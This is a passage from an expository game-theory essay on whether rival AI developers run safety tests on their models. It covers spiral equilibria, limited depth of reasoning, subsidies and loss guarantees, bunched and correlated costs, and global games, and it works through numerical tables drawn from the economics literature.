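For the first part, joint skipping is always an equilibrium because no type tests alone. Suppose there were another equilibrium, and call the higher of its two thresholds k₁ and the lower k₂. The developer with threshold k₁ is indifferent at that cost, so its rival must test with probability (k₁ + L)/S. But the rival tests with probability F(k₂), which is no higher than F(k₁), and F(k₁) is lower than (k₁ + L)/S by the multiplier condition, a contradiction. For the second part, Baliga and Sjöström use continuity. If the condition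 fails at some cost, then with few enough committed skippers, a developer with that cost is willing to test when all types with lower costs do, and an equilibrium threshold exists at or above that cost.

A uniform prior without committed testers always satisfies the multiplier condition. Both F and the bound are straight lines that reach 1 at the highest possible cost. At the lowest possible cost, F is 0 and the bound is positive (4/10.5 = 0.38 in this example), so F stays below the bound until they meet at the highest cost. Other distributions can violate the condition, for instance if costs near the top of the range are rare enough.

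Baliga and Sjöström present the theorem as a formal version of a story by Schelling. A householder who hears a noise at night goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Jervis had argued that such spirals are partly due to irrationality, since states that understood them could avoid them. In the theorem, the spiral occurs even between rational states that understand it perfectly.

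The spread of distrust depends on types with intermediate costs. Baliga and Sjöström compare their model with an earlier one by Kydd (1997), which has discrete types, greedy states and states that only want security. In Kydd's model, the security-seeking states have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Suppose likewise that a developer's cost is 7 with probability 1/13 and 2 otherwise. Committed skippers are exactly as common as on [0, 6.5], but a developer with a cost of 2 needs a confidence of only 0.6, and has 0.92 if all the low-cost developers test. It is therefore an equilibrium for them all to test. No developers have intermediate costs, such as 5.5 or 4.5, at which fear of the committed skippers would lead them to skip and so give developers with lower costs a reason to skip too.

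The distrust must also be mutual to rule out testing. If one developer's cost is common knowledge and below 5.23, there is an equilibrium in which that developer tests and the other does too unless it is a committed skipper. When costs are uniform on [0, 6.5], a given developer's cost is below 5.23 with probability 80 percent. Joint skipping is still an equilibrium, so common knowledge of one cost makes testing possible but does not guarantee it.

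### How much reasoning the collapse needs

Like the elimination on [−6, 8], the collapse depends on a chain of beliefs about what the rival thinks. For a developer with a cost of 1, the chain has five steps, and it may seem far-fetched that a company would cancel its safety tests because of such reasoning.

The collapse stops at the first level of beliefs about beliefs that leaves out committed skippers. Suppose each developer allows for committed skippers but believes that its rival has never considered the possibility and trusts it to test. It then expects the rival to test at any cost below 6, so its own threshold is 5.23. If both developers think this way, each tests 80 percent of the time. The assumption that the prior is common knowledge rules out such beliefs.

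Even with common knowledge of the prior, developers may not reason far enough. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki 2014) studies players who can work out best replies only a limited number of times. Its main example is Rubinstein's email game, in which two generals want to attack together if the enemy is weak. One of them learns that it is, and their computers exchange confirmations until a message gets lost. Fully rational generals never attack, however many messages arrive, because doubt about the last message spreads back through the earlier ones. Strzalecki proves that generals with limited reasoning can coordinate after a finite number of messages, under fairly general assumptions about what they believe about each other's reasoning abilities. Even generals who reason further than most can coordinate, because they expect their opponents to reason less far.

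In the testing game, the effect of limited reasoning depends on what developers first assume about each other. If they start by assuming that everyone tests, one step of reasoning gives a threshold of 6 and two steps give 5.23. Two developers that stop after two steps test 80 percent of the time, although the only equilibrium is for nobody to test. But models of limited reasoning often assume that a player starts by imagining an opponent who chooses at random. In that case, one step gives a threshold of 1, so a developer tests 15 percent of the time, and two steps are enough to end testing. Limited reasoning therefore sustains testing only where developers already expect each other to test. It need not change the form of their strategies, since *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (Kneeland, 2016) finds that such models also predict threshold strategies in related games.

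Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, raise a subtler objection. Standard game theory assumes that players reason without limit, believe that the others do too, believe that the others believe this, and so on forever. In Heifetz and Kets's model, players still reason without limit, and their beliefs about each other's reasoning fail only at some very high level. Even then, several outcomes can survive elimination in games where the standard assumptions leave only one. On [0, 6.5], such remote doubts would make no difference, because elimination is complete after five rounds. They matter more when committed skippers are so rare that elimination takes dozens of rounds.

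The usual reply to all these objections is that developers can reach a unique equilibrium by adapting to each other over time, as they could when costs were uniform on [−6, 8]. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proves this for a wide class of learning processes, including Bayesian learning. Its examples include arms races in which states have private information about the cost of weapons.

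On this view, the table of the collapse can be read as showing successive generations of models. Suppose that two developers start by testing every model, draw new costs for each generation, and respond to how often the other tested in the previous one. When they first reconsider, the committed skippers stop testing, and testing falls to 92 percent, then to 80, 62 and 34 percent, and finally to zero. Neither developer has to think about what the other thinks. Strzalecki mentions an experiment that went the same way, in which players of an email game coordinated at first but needed more and more messages as they repeated it, until they could no longer coordinate.

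The reply is weaker if the developers have few chances to learn. A company that releases a handful of major models may see its rival's choice too few times to distinguish a testing rate of 92 percent from one of 80 percent. Repetition also allows other strategies, such as testing for as long as the rival does, which can support joint testing even where a single round cannot. Milgrom and Roberts's result applies to developers that adapt to each other without trying to influence each other.

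### Subsidies

When costs are uniform on [0, 6.5], a government that wants both developers to test could pay a subsidy s for each test. If both developers know about the subsidy, they play the game with net costs uniform on [−s, 6.5 − s]. A subsidy just above 0.5 brings the highest net cost below 6, so no committed skippers remain and joint testing becomes an equilibrium. Joint skipping also remains an equilibrium until the subsidy exceeds 4, when some developers have net costs below −4 and are willing to test alone.

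| Subsidy per test | Range of net costs | Equilibria | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 6.5] | nobody tests | none |
| 1 | [−1, 5.5] | nobody tests, everyone tests | 86% |
| 2 | [−2, 4.5] | nobody tests, everyone tests | 57% |
| 3 | [−3, 3.5] | nobody tests, everyone tests | 29% |
| 4.1 | [−4.1, 2.4] | everyone tests | none |

The table leaves out the unstable third equilibrium, but its last column gives the probability that a developer tests in that equilibrium, (4 − s)/3.5. With a subsidy of 2, developers will move towards joint testing if each thinks the other is more than 57 percent likely to test. If nobody has tested so far, even a subsidy of 3 may have no effect.

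Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, also distinguishes between making an outcome possible and making it the only one. In his simplest example, a project succeeds only if both players join, and each knows the other's costs. If players may hold any belief that is consistent with an equilibrium, a subsidy guarantees success only if it makes at least one player better off joining whatever the other does. Subsidising that player is then enough, because the other will follow. Such schemes, called "divide and conquer" in the literature he reviews, give identical players different amounts.

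Unequal subsidies are also cheaper in the testing game. If both developers get the same subsidy, the government must offer each more than 4, and it pays more than 8 in total because both then test. It could instead offer 6.3 to one and 0.51 to the other. The first developer then tests with probability 35 percent even if the other does not, which is just enough for the second developer's lowest-cost types to test as well. This leads more types of the first developer to test, and the cascade continues until everyone tests, at a total cost of 6.81. However, it is difficult to justify paying one company twelve times as much as an identical competitor.

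A subsidy large enough to make testing the only outcome also makes developers test when it isn't worthwhile. Heijmans warns against aggressive subsidies when the planner does not know in advance which outcome is best. His examples include nuclear power, where the US Navy's early preference for light-water reactors helped them dominate the industry, although there is now evidence that two competing designs were better. A government that pays for one kind of safety test could similarly make that test the standard before anyone knows whether it finds the dangerous faults.

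### Compensation for testing alone

Most of the subsidy of 4 covers a loss that never occurs. The subsidy has to be that large because a developer might test alone and lose L = 4, but once the subsidy is in place, everyone tests. A government could therefore promise to compensate developers for the loss of 4 only if it happens. This guarantee reduces a developer's L to 0, so it is willing to test alone whenever its net cost is below 0, instead of below −4.

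The guarantee is sufficient when combined with a subsidy just above 0.5. Net costs then run from just below −0.5 to just below 6. The types with the lowest costs are now committed testers and no type is a committed skipper, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to test. Nobody tests alone, so the government never pays compensation. It spends a little over 0.5 per developer instead of a little over 4.

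Neither measure is enough on its own. With compensation alone, net costs still run from 0 to 6.5. No type has a cost below 0 and some have costs above 6, so nobody tests. With the small subsidy alone, joint skipping remains an equilibrium.

Economists have proposed the same device for other problems. Diamond and Dybvig, in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), model a bank whose depositors may all withdraw their money because they expect the others to, and show that government deposit insurance can improve on ordinary deposit contracts. An insured depositor has no reason to join a run, so the insurer may never have to pay. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, applies the idea to projects that need many contributors. The organiser promises a bonus to everyone who pledged if the project attracts too few pledges, so pledging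 is the best choice whatever the others do.

In practice, such promises can cost money. Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses have worked in his laboratory experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. But according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk, organisers pay the bonuses about 33 percent of the time, although in theory they should never have to.

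The testing game suggests one reason to expect payouts. With full compensation and a subsidy of 0.6, it takes 23 rounds of elimination to establish that everyone tests, compared with the five rounds it took for testing to collapse without help. Developers that stop reasoning sooner, or that learn from experience, will sometimes test alone in the meantime. A subsidy of 1 cuts the process to nine rounds, and a subsidy of 2 cuts it to four, so a government that doubts developers will reason far enough ahead has reason to pay more than the minimum.

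Compensation also creates incentive problems. *Bank Runs*, which extends Diamond and Dybvig's model, treats such problems as the main drawback of deposit insurance. A developer that tests alone could exaggerate the sales it has lost, and the government would have to establish that its rival skipped the tests. If developers expect the government to dispute such claims, they will count on less than full compensation. If they expect to recover only 3 of the 4 units, L is effectively 1, and the subsidy must exceed 1 instead of 0.5 to make joint testing the only equilibrium.

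## Costs that are bunched or nearly known

Under a uniform prior, each one-unit rise in the threshold adds the same share of types. Real testing costs are more likely to be bunched. Developers hire from the same pool of specialists and buy computing at similar prices, so most may have costs near some typical figure, with a few far above or below it. The best reply is then a curve that is steep where types are common and flat where they are rare. It can meet the diagonal several times, even when committed types exist at both ends.

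### How dense the costs can be

Let f(k) be the density of the prior at k, which is roughly the share of types in a one-unit band of costs around k. A uniform prior has density 1/w, which gave the best reply a slope of S/w. For any other prior the slope is S·f(k), and it is below 1 everywhere if

f(k) < 1/S

at every cost. The best reply then always rises more slowly than the diagonal and can cross it only once, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. In the example 1/S is 0.1, so every one-unit band of costs has to contain less than 10 percent of types. The uniform prior on [−6, 8] has 7.1 percent in each. Baliga and Sjöström show that for independent types the same bound also guarantees a single equilibrium when actions are strategic substitutes.

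Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, prove a more general theorem that covers many players, more than two actions and some dependence between types. Their condition combines how strongly a player's own type affects its payoff, how strongly the other players' actions affect it, how dense the types are, and how much one player's type reveals about the others'. For two developers with independent costs, the last quantity is zero, and the condition requires only that the density of costs be below 1/S.

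The bound on the density matters only between −L and A, since thresholds always lie in that range. If 40 percent of types had a cost of exactly −5, they would all be committed testers, so the bunching would not matter. The range is S units wide, so if the density is below 1/S throughout, some types must fall outside the range and be committed.

A density above 1/S does not always produce several equilibria, because the best reply may not cross the diagonal where the density is that high. But a subsidy or tax on testing shifts all costs and can move the crossing point to any part of the distribution. So if the density exceeds 1/S anywhere, some subsidy or tax will give the game several equilibria.

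### Normally distributed costs

Suppose that costs follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The density is highest at the mean, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)), so it stays below 1/S if

σ > S/√(2π) ≈ 3.99.

Mason and Valentinyi derive this formula for a large population of players. They also report a result by Morris and Shin that, with strategic complements, a large enough spread is necessary as well as sufficient for a unique equilibrium. For example, when the mean is 1, half of all types have costs below 1, so a threshold of 1 is always an equilibrium. If σ is below 3.99, the best reply is steeper than the diagonal at that point. Since the best reply stays between −4 and 6, it must cross the diagonal again on each side, and each crossing is another equilibrium.

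At σ = 2 the three equilibria are as follows.

| Threshold | Chance of testing | Slope of the best reply | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.93 | 0.7% | 0.10 | yes |
| 1 | 50% | 1.99 | no |
| 5.93 | 99.3% | 0.10 | yes |

Each round of best replies removes about nine tenths of a small departure from either outer equilibrium, but doubles a small departure from the middle one.

Under this prior, committed testers and committed skippers each make up 0.6 percent of types. Elimination from the two ends settled every type's choice under a uniform prior, but here it stalls almost at once. The committed testers give types with costs up to −3.94 a reason to test, and those types extend the range to −3.93. It then stops growing because so few types have costs that low. The same happens at the other end, and more than 98 percent of types remain undecided.

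A small change in costs can now have a large effect that is hard to reverse. Suppose the developers start in the high-testing equilibrium and adjust to each other as the mean cost slowly rises. At a mean of 2 they still test 97 percent of the time, and at 2.45 they test 88 percent. Just beyond that, the equilibrium disappears and the chance of testing drops below 0.1 percent. Lowering the mean back to 1 does not restore testing, because the low-testing equilibrium still exists there. That equilibrium disappears only when the mean falls below −0.45.

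Even a unique equilibrium can be very sensitive to the mean cost. With σ = 4, just above the bound, raising the mean from 1 to 1.1 cuts the chance that a developer tests from 50 to 30 percent. The higher cost directly accounts for only one percentage point of that drop.

### Nearly known costs

When both developers had a known cost of 2, the game had three equilibria: both test, both skip, or each tests with probability 0.6. In the next table, the costs instead follow a normal distribution centered on 2, which is then narrowed.

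| σ | Lowest chance of testing | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% (only equilibrium) | – | – |
| 3 | 3% (only equilibrium) | – | – |
| 2 | 0.1% | 71% | 97% |
| 1 | almost 0 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 61% | almost 100% |
| 0 (known cost) | 0 | 60% | 100% |

With a mean of 2, the extra equilibria appear once σ falls below about 2.4. As σ shrinks further, the three equilibria approach those of the game with known costs. This convergence is an instance of a general theorem in Harsanyi's *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973). The theorem applies when a small private disturbance, independent of everyone else's, is added to each player's payoffs in almost any game with known payoffs. Each equilibrium of the original game, including those in which players randomise, then has an equilibrium of the disturbed game close to it. In the disturbed game players almost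 never randomise, because almost every type strictly prefers one action.

Game theorists call this purification, and they use it to explain what a randomised strategy means. At σ = 0.5, a developer in the middle equilibrium tests if its cost is below 2.15 and skips otherwise. Its rival doesn't know the cost, so the choice looks random to the rival, with a 61 percent chance of testing. The developer doesn't have to toss a weighted coin, which would seem an odd way for a company to decide on safety tests, especially since it would be indifferent between the outcomes. Purification doesn't make this equilibrium more likely to last, because it is still a tipping point, and a slight rise in either developer's confidence that the other will test leads both towards testing.

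Baliga and Sjöström explain that their arms race result, in which a tiny chance of meeting a committed hawk makes every state build weapons, requires enough uncertainty about the size of the payoffs. It therefore doesn't conflict with Harsanyi's theorem. If nearly all the probability lies close to a single cost, the multiplier condition fails. Two developers can both be almost certain that they are playing a Stag Hunt and still have only one equilibrium, but only if they are unsure whether the rival's cost is closer to 1 or to 5. This condition assumes that costs are independent, since a small amount of highly correlated uncertainty can also leave a single equilibrium.

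### When high costs are common or rare

The multiplier condition applies when there are committed skippers but no committed testers. It requires F to stay on or below a certain straight line, and if it holds, fear of the skippers ends all testing. Baliga and Sjöström show that a concave distribution of weapons costs satisfies their condition and that a sufficiently convex one violates it. The testing game reverses the order of the types, so a convex F, whose density rises with cost, satisfies the condition, and a sufficiently concave F, whose density falls with cost, violates it.

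Two priors on [0, 6.5] show the difference. In the first, the density rises in a straight line from zero, so

F(k) = (k/6.5)².

This curve lies below the uniform one, which already satisfied the condition, and nobody tests. In the second prior, the density falls in a straight line to zero, so

F(k) = 1 − (1 − k/6.5)².

At a cost of 3.25, the multiplier condition requires F to be at most 0.69, but here F is 0.75. Joint skipping is still an equilibrium, but there is now also a stable equilibrium with a threshold of 5.92, in which developers test 99 percent of the time. The tipping point between the two equilibria is at 69 percent.

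The second prior has few committed skippers, about 0.6 percent, but that alone doesn't protect testing. When costs were uniform on [0, 6.01], only one type in 600 was a committed skipper and testing still collapsed. The types just below the committed skippers were as common as any others, so each group that gave up testing was large enough to deter the next. Under the second prior's falling density, those types are nearly as rare as the committed skippers, so their decision to skip barely changes anyone's confidence and the next group keeps testing.

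If the developers share the same prior and both kinds of committed types exist, a concave F guarantees a single equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström give this as an alternative to the density bound, which a concave F may violate in places. The best reply starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so if it bends in only one direction, it crosses the diagonal only once. A convex F therefore also guarantees a single equilibrium. There can be several equilibria only if the best reply bends both ways, as it does when costs bunch in the middle.

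### A few separate cost levels

Bunching is most extreme when only a few costs are possible. When costs were either 2 or 7, the low-cost developers could still test together with one committed skipper in 13. They need a confidence of only 0.6 to test, so testing together remains an equilibrium for them with up to 40 percent committed skippers.

More generally, let c be the highest cost of any type that isn't a committed skipper. That type needs a confidence of (c + L)/S, so all such types can test together as long as the share of committed skippers is at most

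(A − c)/S.

This is 40 percent for c = 2 and 10 percent for c = 5, and it falls to zero as c approaches 6.

Fear that a rival will skip testing can spread from one cost level to the next if the levels are close enough together. Suppose that 55 percent of developers have a cost of 2, 30 percent a cost of 5 and 15 percent a cost of 7. A developer with a cost of 5 needs to be 90 percent sure that its rival will test, but it can be at most 85 percent sure because developers with a cost of 7 skip. It therefore skips too. That leaves at most a 55 percent chance that the rival tests, which is too low for a developer with a cost of 2, so nobody tests. If only 8 percent had a cost of 7 and 62 percent a cost of 2, a developer with a cost of 5 could be up to 92 percent sure of its rival, and the fear would not spread.

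If costs vary continuously, even a very small share of committed skippers can start the chain, because some types have costs so close to 6 that a tiny chance of meeting a skipper deters them from investing. If costs come in separate levels, there is a gap between 6 and the next level down, so a small enough share of skippers deters no one else.

Randomisation also returns when many developers have the same cost. With costs of 2 or 7 and 20 percent committed skippers, there is a third equilibrium in which each low-cost developer tests with probability 0.75. The rival then tests with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which makes a developer with a cost of 2 indifferent between testing and skipping. A threshold can't produce this outcome, because it treats all developers with a cost of 2 alike. If their costs differed even slightly, a threshold could separate the three quarters with the lowest costs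 from the rest, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Developers don't have to randomise in this game, since there are also equilibria in which all the low-cost developers test or everyone skips.

Baliga and Sjöström contrast their model of the arms race with a discrete-type model, Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). Each state in Kydd's model is one of four types, because it is either greedy or security-seeking and either trusting or fearful. Whether it is trusting or fearful depends on private and sometimes mistaken intelligence about the other state. States choose whether to build weapons only in the first of two rounds, so each can draw conclusions from the other's build-up before the second. Kydd finds that a state can rationally become more fearful when the other builds up, without any psychological bias. A security-seeking state can sometimes show its intentions by not building,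 especially if it is weak or if racing and war would cost it a great deal. Fear in Kydd's model grows as states observe each other, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's it spreads from type to type before either state acts.

Kydd's distinction between trusting and fearful types matters even in a single round of the testing game. Suppose that 30 percent of developers have a cost of 7 and always skip testing, while the rest have a cost of 2. Without further information, all low-cost developers can test, because each sees a 70 percent chance that its rival will test. Now suppose each developer gets a private report on whether its rival is one that always skips, and the report is right 80 percent of the time. After a bad report, a low-cost developer puts only a 37 percent chance on its rival having a low cost, so it skips. After a good report, that chance is 90 percent. But a low-cost rival will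 have received a bad report one time in five and skipped, so the chance that the rival tests is only 72 percent. That is still high enough for trusting developers, those with a good report, to test.

Two low-cost developers now test together in only 64 percent of cases, even in the best equilibrium. Although the reports save some developers from testing alone against a rival that would skip regardless, a low-cost developer's average payoff falls from 1 to 0.76. It would benefit from a report that only it received, but it loses more from the chance that its rival receives a false report about it.

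### Developers with different priors

So far the two developers have agreed on F. Suppose instead that each has its own view of the other's costs, and that each knows the other's view but doesn't adopt it. Let F₁ be the first developer's prior about the second developer's cost, and F₂ the second's prior about the first's. The equilibrium thresholds satisfy

k₁ = S·F₁(k₂) − L and k₂ = S·F₂(k₁) − L.

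The true distribution of costs appears in neither equation. It affects how often the developers test, but not the thresholds they use.

Unfounded pessimism about the other developer's costs can therefore reduce testing. If actual costs are uniform on [−6, 8] but both developers believe that the other's are uniform on [−5, 9], both use a threshold of −1.5. Each expects the other to test 25 percent of the time but actually tests 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if both had the right prior. If only one is pessimistic and the other knows it, the pessimist tests 40 percent of the time and its rival 43 percent. The rival has the right prior about the pessimist's costs, but it tests less than 50 percent of the time because it knows that pessimism makes the other developer less likely to test.

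Even when the developers' priors differ, there is only one equilibrium if both densities are below 1/S. One developer's density can exceed that bound if the other's prior is spread out enough, because the equilibrium is unique whenever the product of the steepest slopes of the two best replies is below 1. If one prior is uniform over a width of 8 and the other over a width of 14, the best replies have slopes of 1.25 and 0.71. The product is 0.89, so any gap between a pair of thresholds and the equilibrium shrinks over two rounds of replies.

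Developers may also disagree about the world rather than about each other, for example about how likely an untested model is to cause an expensive accident. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, studies this kind of disagreement in a game where many players each decide whether to attack a status quo, such as a currency peg, which falls if the share of players attacking exceeds its strength. The players have different prior expectations of that strength, and everyone knows how these expectations are distributed. If their standard deviation is above 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, there is only one threshold equilibrium, however precise the players' private information is.

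This is the bound for normally distributed costs with S = 1. Kuhle explains that when opinions differ more widely, fewer players hold moderate views, at which their choice depends on what the others do. In the testing game, a developer that expects more accidents also expects a larger private benefit from testing, so its c is lower. Disagreement about accidents therefore widens the distribution of costs and makes a single equilibrium more likely, even if all developers spend the same amount on each test.

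## Costs that move together

In the games so far, a developer's own cost told it nothing about its rival's. That is hard to believe of companies that rent computing from the same few suppliers and compete for the same evaluators. A developer that finds testing unexpectedly expensive has some reason to think that its rival does too. To model this, split each cost into two parts,

c = θ + e,

where θ is a component that both developers share, such as the price of computing or the burden of a common rule, and e is private noise from the firm's own circumstances. Neither developer observes θ or the other's noise. Each knows only its own total.

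In the example, θ is uniform on [−6, 8], and each e is drawn independently and uniformly from [−1, 1]. A developer with a cost of 3 knows that θ lies between 2 and 4 and that its rival's cost lies between 1 and 5, so it knows that its rival is not a committed skipper. But a rival with a cost of 5 would know that the first developer's cost could be as high as 7, and the first developer knows this. Doubts of this kind determine what every type does.

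### The global game

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson studied what they called global games, in which the payoffs are drawn at random from some class and each player observes the draw with noise. For two players with two actions each, they showed that as the noise vanishes, repeated elimination of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

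Their paper on stag hunts illustrates the argument with hares. Each hunter looks around the forest and estimates how many hares there are. A hunter who sees a great many leaves the stag hunt whatever the others do. A hunter who sees slightly fewer would stay if the others did, but he thinks it quite likely that another hunter has seen more and left, so he leaves too. The same reasoning then applies to a hunter who sees fewer still.

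In the testing game, developers with costs above 6 skip testing. A developer with a cost just below 6 thinks its rival's cost is about equally likely to be above or below 6, so it expects the rival to test with a probability of at most slightly more than one half. It would need to be almost certain that the rival will test, so it skips too. This first step shows that developers skip at every cost down to 4.93, where a developer needs 89 percent confidence that its rival will test and there is an 89 percent chance that the rival's cost is below 6. A corresponding process starts from the committed testers.

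| Round | Types that must test | Types that must skip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −4 | above 6 |
| 2 | below −2.93 | above 4.93 |
| 3 | below −2.14 | above 4.14 |
| 4 | below −1.55 | above 3.55 |
| 5 | below −1.08 | above 3.08 |

To see where the process ends, suppose that every type above some k has already turned to skipping, and take a developer whose cost is exactly k. Because θ is uniform, its cost gives no hint as to whether its own noise is high or low. The two noise terms come from the same distribution, so the rival's cost is equally likely to be above k or below it. The rival therefore tests with a probability of at most one half, and testing is worth at most S/2 − L − k. While k is above 1 this is negative, and the skipping spreads further. The same argument from below spreads testing upwards while k is below 1. The two processes meet at

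k = S/2 − L = (A − L)/2 = 1,

the cost below which Test is risk-dominant.

The threshold does not depend on the size of the noise, which Van Damme and Carlsson find remarkable. It is 1 whether e varies by 1 or by a thousandth. Two developers with costs near 2 can therefore know each other's costs almost exactly, and know that joint testing would bring each of them about 4, yet both skip testing.

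Smaller noise makes the reasoning longer. When e varies by up to 1, a developer with a cost of 2 learns in the ninth round that it should skip testing, but when e varies by up to 0.1, it takes about 70 rounds. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited his hunters with far less rationality. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, answer that nobody has to go through the rounds. A player will make the equilibrium choice if it estimates its payoff, assumes the other is equally likely to choose either action, and picks the better action on that basis. Morris and Shin call this belief about the other player Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. The belief is wrong for most types. For example, a developer with a cost of −2 can be certain that its rival will test. But these types are far enough from the threshold that the belief still leads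 them to the right choice.

The even odds depend on the developers having the same threshold. Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, gives a short proof for unequal payoffs, using the fact that the two borderline developers' beliefs always add up to 1. If one is 60 percent sure that its rival will test, the other is 40 percent sure. As the noise shrinks, the two thresholds converge on the cost at which the levels of confidence the developers need in order to test also add up to 1, which is again the boundary of risk dominance. If the second developer would lose only 2 by testing alone, both thresholds approach 1.56. The shared threshold would be 1 if both developers were like the first, and 2 if both were like the second.

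Oyama notes that with more than two actions, such as no testing, light testing and thorough testing, different noise distributions can select different equilibria. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) describes how players' improving moves can also form a cycle when the noise has several dimensions. The spread of behaviour from the extreme types then circulates instead of settling on one outcome.

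### Comparison with independent costs

Independent costs on [−6, 8] also give a threshold of 1, but only because 1 is the middle of that range. If the range shifts to [−5, 9], the threshold falls to −1.5. When costs have a shared component and its range shifts to [−5, 9], the threshold stays at 1, because a borderline developer still thinks its rival is equally likely to have a higher or a lower cost.

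| Change | Independent costs: threshold | Chance of testing | Shared component: threshold | Chance of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| All costs rise by 1 | −1.5 | 25% | 1 | 43% |
| A rises from 6 to 7 | 3.33 | 67% | 1.5 | 54% |
| L falls from 4 to 3 | 2.4 | 60% | 1.5 | 54% |

When developers' costs move together, a general rise in costs has only its direct effect of 7 points. A developer can predict its rival's cost better from its own cost than from the range of possible costs, so news of a general rise doesn't make it less confident that the rival will test. Rewarding joint testing and protecting lone testers also become equally effective, since each is worth half a unit to a developer that thinks its rival is as likely to test as not.

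Correlation also prevents many mismatches. If the noise is tiny, the developers almost always make the same choice, testing when θ is below 1 and skipping when it is above. A developer's average payoff is then 4.25, compared with 1.75 when costs are independent. The remaining waste occurs when θ is between 1 and 6, which happens 36 percent of the time, because both developers skip although both would gain from testing together.

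Testing can also survive on [0, 6.5], where a few committed skippers ended it earlier. Let θ be uniform on that range, with very small noise. Skipping spreads down from 6 as before, but it stops at 1, where an even chance that the other developer tests is enough to make testing worthwhile for the borderline developer. There is thus a stable equilibrium in which developers with costs below 1 test. Joint skipping is still an equilibrium.

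### The condition for correlated costs

When costs are independent, all types of a developer hold the same belief about the rival, so every best response is a threshold. When costs are correlated, that belief varies with type. The best response to a threshold is still a threshold, because a developer with a higher cost finds testing more expensive and also thinks its rival less likely to test, and both effects favour skipping. If the rival tested only at high costs, the effects would conflict, because a developer with a higher cost would think its rival more likely to test. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this pattern cannot be an equilibrium if their condition for correlated types holds.

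Let F(s|t) be the chance that the rival's cost is below s when the developer's own cost is t. Write F₁ for the rate at which this chance rises with s, and F₂ for the rate at which it changes with t. F₁ is the density of the rival's cost as the developer sees it. F₂ is zero for independent costs and otherwise negative or zero, because Baliga and Sjöström assume that a higher cost of its own never makes a developer more optimistic about its rival's. The game has exactly one equilibrium if

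F₁ + F₂ < 1/S

for all s and t. With independent costs this is the familiar bound on the density.

Correlation moves the two terms in opposite directions. It leads a developer to expect a rival like itself, which concentrates the rival's possible costs in a narrow band and raises F₁. In the example, F₁ reaches 0.5 at the developer's own cost, five times the bound of 0.1, but F₂ is −0.5 there and cancels it. Suppose both developers lower their thresholds from 1 to 0.9. If a developer with a cost of 0.9 held the same beliefs as one with a cost of 1, it would think its rival about 5 percentage points less likely to test. Its expected payoff from testing would fall by half a unit, more than the 0.1 it gains from its lower cost, and testing would unravel. But a developer with a cost of 0.9 also expects its rival's cost to be slightly lower, which raises its estimate by the same 5 points. It therefore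 strictly prefers to test, and the thresholds move back up.

Baliga and Sjöström show that when the shared component and the noise are both uniform, the two terms cancel at any noise level. For this the coordination types must lie far enough inside the range of θ, since near its ends a developer can tell something about its own noise. For other smooth distributions the sum goes to zero as the noise vanishes. (In games of free-riding the second term changes sign, so correlation works against a single equilibrium.)

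### Large private differences or strong correlation

It may seem odd that wide uncertainty about the rival guaranteed a single equilibrium when costs were independent, while here very narrow uncertainty can do so. Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, brings the two results together for normally distributed payoffs. In the testing game, if each cost has standard deviation σ and the correlation between the costs is r, his condition becomes

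σ > (S/√(2π)) · √((1 − r)/(1 + r)).

| Correlation r | σ needed for a single equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.99 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 |

Independent costs with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 produced three equilibria. Only one of them remains if the correlation between the developers' costs is above about 0.6. According to Ui, elimination continues as long as a developer near the edge of the undecided range thinks the odds that its rival is beyond that edge are roughly even. A developer thinks this when its rival's cost could be almost anything, and also when its rival's cost is probably close to its own.

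Baliga and Sjöström report that Morris and Shin reached the same conclusion for a broader class of games, where a unique equilibrium can come from large private differences or from high correlation. Harsanyi's purification theorem showed that small, independent differences don't produce one. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the contrast with a second version of their hunt, in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare. If that chance is small enough, hunting the stag together remains an equilibrium even when the stag is worth little more than the safe alternative. They conclude that whether to model uncertainty as independent or correlated depends on the situation.

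Baliga and Sjöström doubt that the limit of vanishing noise describes conflicts well, because each side is then very sure of the other's payoffs, and they think real uncertainty is often large. The objection also applies to AI developers, but only to the limit. If the shared component of costs is uniformly distributed, the threshold is 1 even with considerable noise.

### Public information

A more serious objection is that better public information about costs can produce several equilibria. Suppose θ is normally distributed around a publicly known estimate m, with standard deviation τ, and the private noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If m = 1 and τ = 2, there is one equilibrium, in which each developer tests half the time. If a trade journal then publishes a careful survey of testing costs that leaves the estimate at 1 but reduces τ to 1, the game has three equilibria, with thresholds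 of −2.55, 1 and 4.55. Developers almost never test at the lowest threshold and almost always test at the highest.

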